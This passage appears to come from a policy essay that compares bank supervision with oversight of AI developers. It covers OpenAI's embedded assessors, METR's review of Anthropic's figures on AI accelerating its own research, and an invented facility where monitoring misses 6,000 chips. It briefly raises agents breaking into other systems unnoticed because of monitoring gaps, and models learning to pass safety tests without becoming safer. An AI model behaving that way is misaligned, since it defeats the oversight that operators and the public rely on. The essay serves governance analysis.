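| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

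These terms are better for assessors than earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI may no longer request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential to the deal.

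OpenAI still approves the assessors and decides whether they get any further access they ask for, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Assessors who disagree can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted report. Transluce therefore needs permission from the company it is assessing, whereas the FDIC needed it from another agency at Washington Mutual. The bar on publishing results about internal models is also a serious restriction if Apollo Research is right that much of the danger comes before release.

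Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who think the program falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such work exist yet.

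### METR's finding on Anthropic's August risk report

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report is an example of these assessors' findings. One risk the report covered was that AI would take over the work of improving AI, and models would advance faster than people could keep them safe. In the version published in August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version that METR read, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from numbers in the confidential version.

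The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause of the increase (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. As with IndyMac's capital ratio, the firm itself produced the number that decided whether a threshold applied, but Anthropic, unlike IndyMac, gave an outsider the figures needed to challenge it.

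METR (2026) had criticized the same part of Anthropic's February report in a May review, which accepted that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no," and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The August report discussed such a speed-up, so the company had apparently corrected part of the problem. A bank examiner would have to decide whether the November criticism was a new finding or an old one still open, a distinction that was unclear in Washington Mutual's records.

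METR could not compel Anthropic to change anything, but it could publish its conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Bank examiners' findings are binding but secret, whereas the public can read METR's conclusions in outline but has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

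Publicity may still have some effect. In the week METR published, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing does not prove that METR's criticism caused the change, and a company about to sell shares has other reasons to disclose risks.

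METR's work took little labor by banking standards. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, compared with more than 31,000 hours for OTS's last full examination of Washington Mutual. OTS had far more subjects to cover, but a small expert team with good access can still find something important, and more hours would not have given METR the power to act on it.

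### Design choices and their costs

No rule forced the FDIC to decide what to do when Signature Bank kept failing to produce an adequate emergency funding plan. A facility supervisor could attach a deadline to every serious finding. If the operator missed it, the supervisor would have to take the next step unless a named official refused in writing and gave reasons. Officials could still choose to wait, but they would leave a record, and waiting would no longer be the safest choice for them. The time allowed should run from when inspectors tell the operator about the problem, because the FDIC's liquidity letters to Signature came more than seven months after each review began. Inspectors may write fewer findings if each one sets a deadline, or may close findings on a promise to fix the problem, as OTS did. A different inspector should therefore confirm each closure, which takes more staff.

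Unlike OTS at Washington Mutual, a facility supervisor should own the database of findings, give each weakness one permanent number, and require test results before anyone closes a finding. But thieves and foreign governments would want such a database, because it would list the security weaknesses of some of the world's most valuable computing sites. Attackers already target evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its access keys to public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

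The supervisor should also be able to order an operator to take less risk while it repairs its procedures. None of the open supervisory findings at Silicon Valley Bank required the bank to do this. At an AI facility, such an order might limit the size of a training run, disconnect agents from the internet, or delay the internal use of a new model. These orders make inspectors partly responsible for engineering decisions, and a wrong order leaves expensive chips idle. The supervisor also needs a way to act when managers will not or cannot comply. FINMA issued many orders to Credit Suisse, but they left the same people in charge. An AI supervisor could require the company to hand the affected system to an outsider, though the outsider might run it badly.

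A second agency should have access without first having to prove danger, as the FDIC had to do at Washington Mutual. Access that depends on someone's request may go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The second agency should also see several facilities, because comparisons reveal outliers. First Republic's examiners had no figures showing how much more exposed it was than other large banks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several developers at once for a similar purpose, although each company approved what METR could disclose about it. OpenAI's four assessors each cover a different subject, so they don't provide second opinions on the same questions. A second agency takes up more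 of operators' time and gives more people access to secrets, and it may agree with the first, as the FDIC did for years.

Funding a supervisor is harder to arrange for AI than for banking because there would be so few licensees. Washington Mutual paid at most 15 percent of OTS's fees, but five licensees of equal size would each pay 20 percent. Congress could pay for the agency from general taxes, or set the fee by law so that the agency gained nothing by keeping a licensee happy. Either way, politicians could cut the budget of an agency that annoyed a powerful industry.

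Current assessors are funded in different ways. METR received free use of Anthropic's models for its November assessment but no payment from the company, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, but acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluators. Accenture will find it harder than METR to look independent of Anthropic. The FDIC's slowness at Signature suggests that better funding may not be enough.

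Some triggers should apply before any harm occurs, because the prompt corrective action rule took effect only after a bank's capital fell, which was often too late. A supervisor could act when agents leave the area assigned to them, when a monitoring system fails a test, or when a model reaches a set level of ability. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is already such a trigger, but Anthropic decides whether it has been met.

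An outside judge would still have trouble with it. METR's main estimate was that the company's capability scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If the law imposed a costly measure once the rate doubled, the operator and the supervisor would argue over statistics for months. Triggers based on simple events, such as a failed test, are easier to enforce, although operators will learn to pass the test.

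### One finding under such a schedule

Cedar Ridge is an invented facility with 100,000 AI chips. Its owner rents 30,000 of them to a developer that runs research agents on them. Inspectors find that the developer's monitoring software receives no records from 6,000 of these chips. If an agent on those 6,000 chips tried to break into another company's computers, nobody would notice.

The table assumes that the developer keeps failing its tests. It prices idle chips at an invented $2 per hour each, so stopping work on 6,000 chips for 30 days (720 hours) costs about $8.6 million.

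| Day | Step | Cost of idle chips per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors tell both companies and enter the finding in the supervisor's database | None |
| 7 | The supervisor sends the written finding; the owner disconnects agents on the 6,000 chips from the internet | None |
| 30 | The fix is due; a different inspector tests 60 of the 6,000 chips, chosen at random | None |
| 35 | 15 of the 60 still send no records; the developer must stop running agents on all 6,000 | $8.6 million |
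| 65 | A second test fails; the developer may run agents on only half of its 30,000 chips | $21.6 million |
| 95 | A third test fails; after a hearing, the supervisor suspends the developer's license at the site | $43.2 million |

A sample of 60 chips is large enough to catch even a small gap in the records. If only 5 percent of the chips sent no records, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.95^60, or about 5 percent.

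On day 35, the supervisor's head of licensing could refuse to take the next step. Suppose a broken server is causing the remaining gap and its replacement will arrive in ten days, which is a good reason to wait. The official would record this reason, set the refusal to expire on day 45, and send a copy to the second agency. If the server had not arrived by then, the official would have to stop the agents or sign a second refusal, which would be harder to defend.

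The early steps are cheap and easy to reverse, so they are easier to justify on weak evidence. Suppose a break-in would do $1 billion of damage and each step would certainly prevent it. Stopping the 6,000 chips for a month would be worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that month exceeded 0.9 percent, but suspending the developer's whole operation would require a chance above 4.3 percent. The whole schedule takes about three months, whereas Harbor Bank's first binding order took 29.

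### Where banks are a poor guide

Compute facilities have no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. Capital is a flawed measure, but all banks calculate it by similar rules, and hundreds of failures have shown what happens when it runs out. Facility supervisors would have neither a common measure of risk nor a long record of losses. Developers report results on safety tests, but Cotra notes that a model may have learned to do well on the test without becoming safer. Supervisors could begin by requiring reports of near misses, but it could still take years to learn which warning signs precede serious harm. Until then, nobody could say how often a given trigger for intervention would be wrong.

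A bank makes its own loans and keeps its own accounts, but an AI facility's owner and the developer who uses it may be different companies. At Cedar Ridge, the developer knows what the agents are doing, but the owner, who may not know, controls the building and can disconnect the network. If a supervisor had authority over only one of them, each could blame the other. The developer could also move its work to another site or another country without resolving the problem. A finding about a developer's methods should therefore apply at every licensed facility the developer uses.

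Closing a facility is in some ways easier than closing a bank. A facility has no depositors to start a run, so the supervisor can announce a problem without making it fail, and chips that stop today can start again next week. But hospitals or businesses that rent computers in the same building might lose service, so the supervisor would need to be able to stop one customer without shutting down the rest. The benefit is also less certain. A failed bank's losses stop growing once a receiver takes over, but a dangerous model may already have copies elsewhere that closing one building would not affect.

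Bank agencies keep findings secret partly to avoid runs. A supervisor of AI computing facilities could publish more, but describing a security flaw helps attackers until the operator repairs it, and details of training methods help competitors. The supervisor might publish the date and general subject of each serious finding at once and the details after the repair.

AI also changes much faster than banking. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a twelve-month examination cycle, that implies:

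2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

By the end of the cycle, models could therefore complete tasks about ten times as long as at the beginning. Task length would roughly triple in the 180 days that the OCC allows for proposing an enforcement action. METR's review appeared 113 days after July 15, the date of the models it discussed, and task length would about double in that time.

The doubling time measures capability, not the risk at a facility. A site with good monitoring may become safer while its models become more capable, and a site that only answers customers' questions may pose little danger however capable its models are. But an inspector's conclusions about what agents can do would go out of date within months, so a yearly rating would make little sense. Supervisors would do better to repeat the important tests whenever a developer starts using a much stronger model.

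### The case against automatic escalation

Critics of automatic escalation could object to the false alarms. Suppose inspectors issue 400 findings a year, operators miss the deadline on 100, and 3 of those 100 would lead to serious harm. If the supervisor takes the day-35 step in every case, 97 of the 100 interventions are unnecessary. At $8.6 million each, the interventions cost $860 million. If they prevent all three disasters, the policy is worth the money only if the disasters would have cost an average of more than about $290 million each. Nobody knows the real figures, so critics and supporters can both make a reasonable case.

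Operators may also learn to meet deadlines without reducing danger. Silicon Valley Bank shrank its liquidity shortfall partly by changing the assumptions in its test. A developer under a 30-day limit might patch its monitoring just well enough to pass and put off a better repair that would take 90 days. Inspectors could spend their time on findings that were about to expire, even if a newer one mattered more. Testing the equipment directly, as the inspectors do at Cedar Ridge, guards against superficial fixes better than reviewing a company's written plan does.

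Giving assessors the power to impose measures would also weaken the kind of access METR now has. Its staff learn a good deal from conversations with Anthropic's employees, who have little to lose by being frank with people who cannot give orders. If any admission could start a process that ended with chips being shut down, employees might consult a lawyer before speaking. Bank examiners face the same difficulty, but they have a legal right to the records that voluntary assessors lack. A company that found voluntary assessors too expensive could also end the arrangement, which is a version of Gyges's objection. It may therefore be wise to keep advisory assessors separate from inspectors who can impose measures, even though the two groups would sometimes cover the same ground.

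These objections are strong against automatic shutdowns but much weaker against a rule that requires an official to respond to a warning by either taking a mild, temporary step or signing a refusal. Such a rule does little harm when the warning turns out to be wrong, and it would have applied to several of the longest delays in the bank cases, including Signature's missing funding plan. More severe measures should require a deliberate decision and a hearing, at least until supervisors have a record of how often their warnings are right.

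Developers could try part of this without a new law. Anthropic or OpenAI could promise to answer each of a resident assessor's serious findings within 30 days, name the executive responsible, and let the assessor publish how many findings are still open and how long each has been open.
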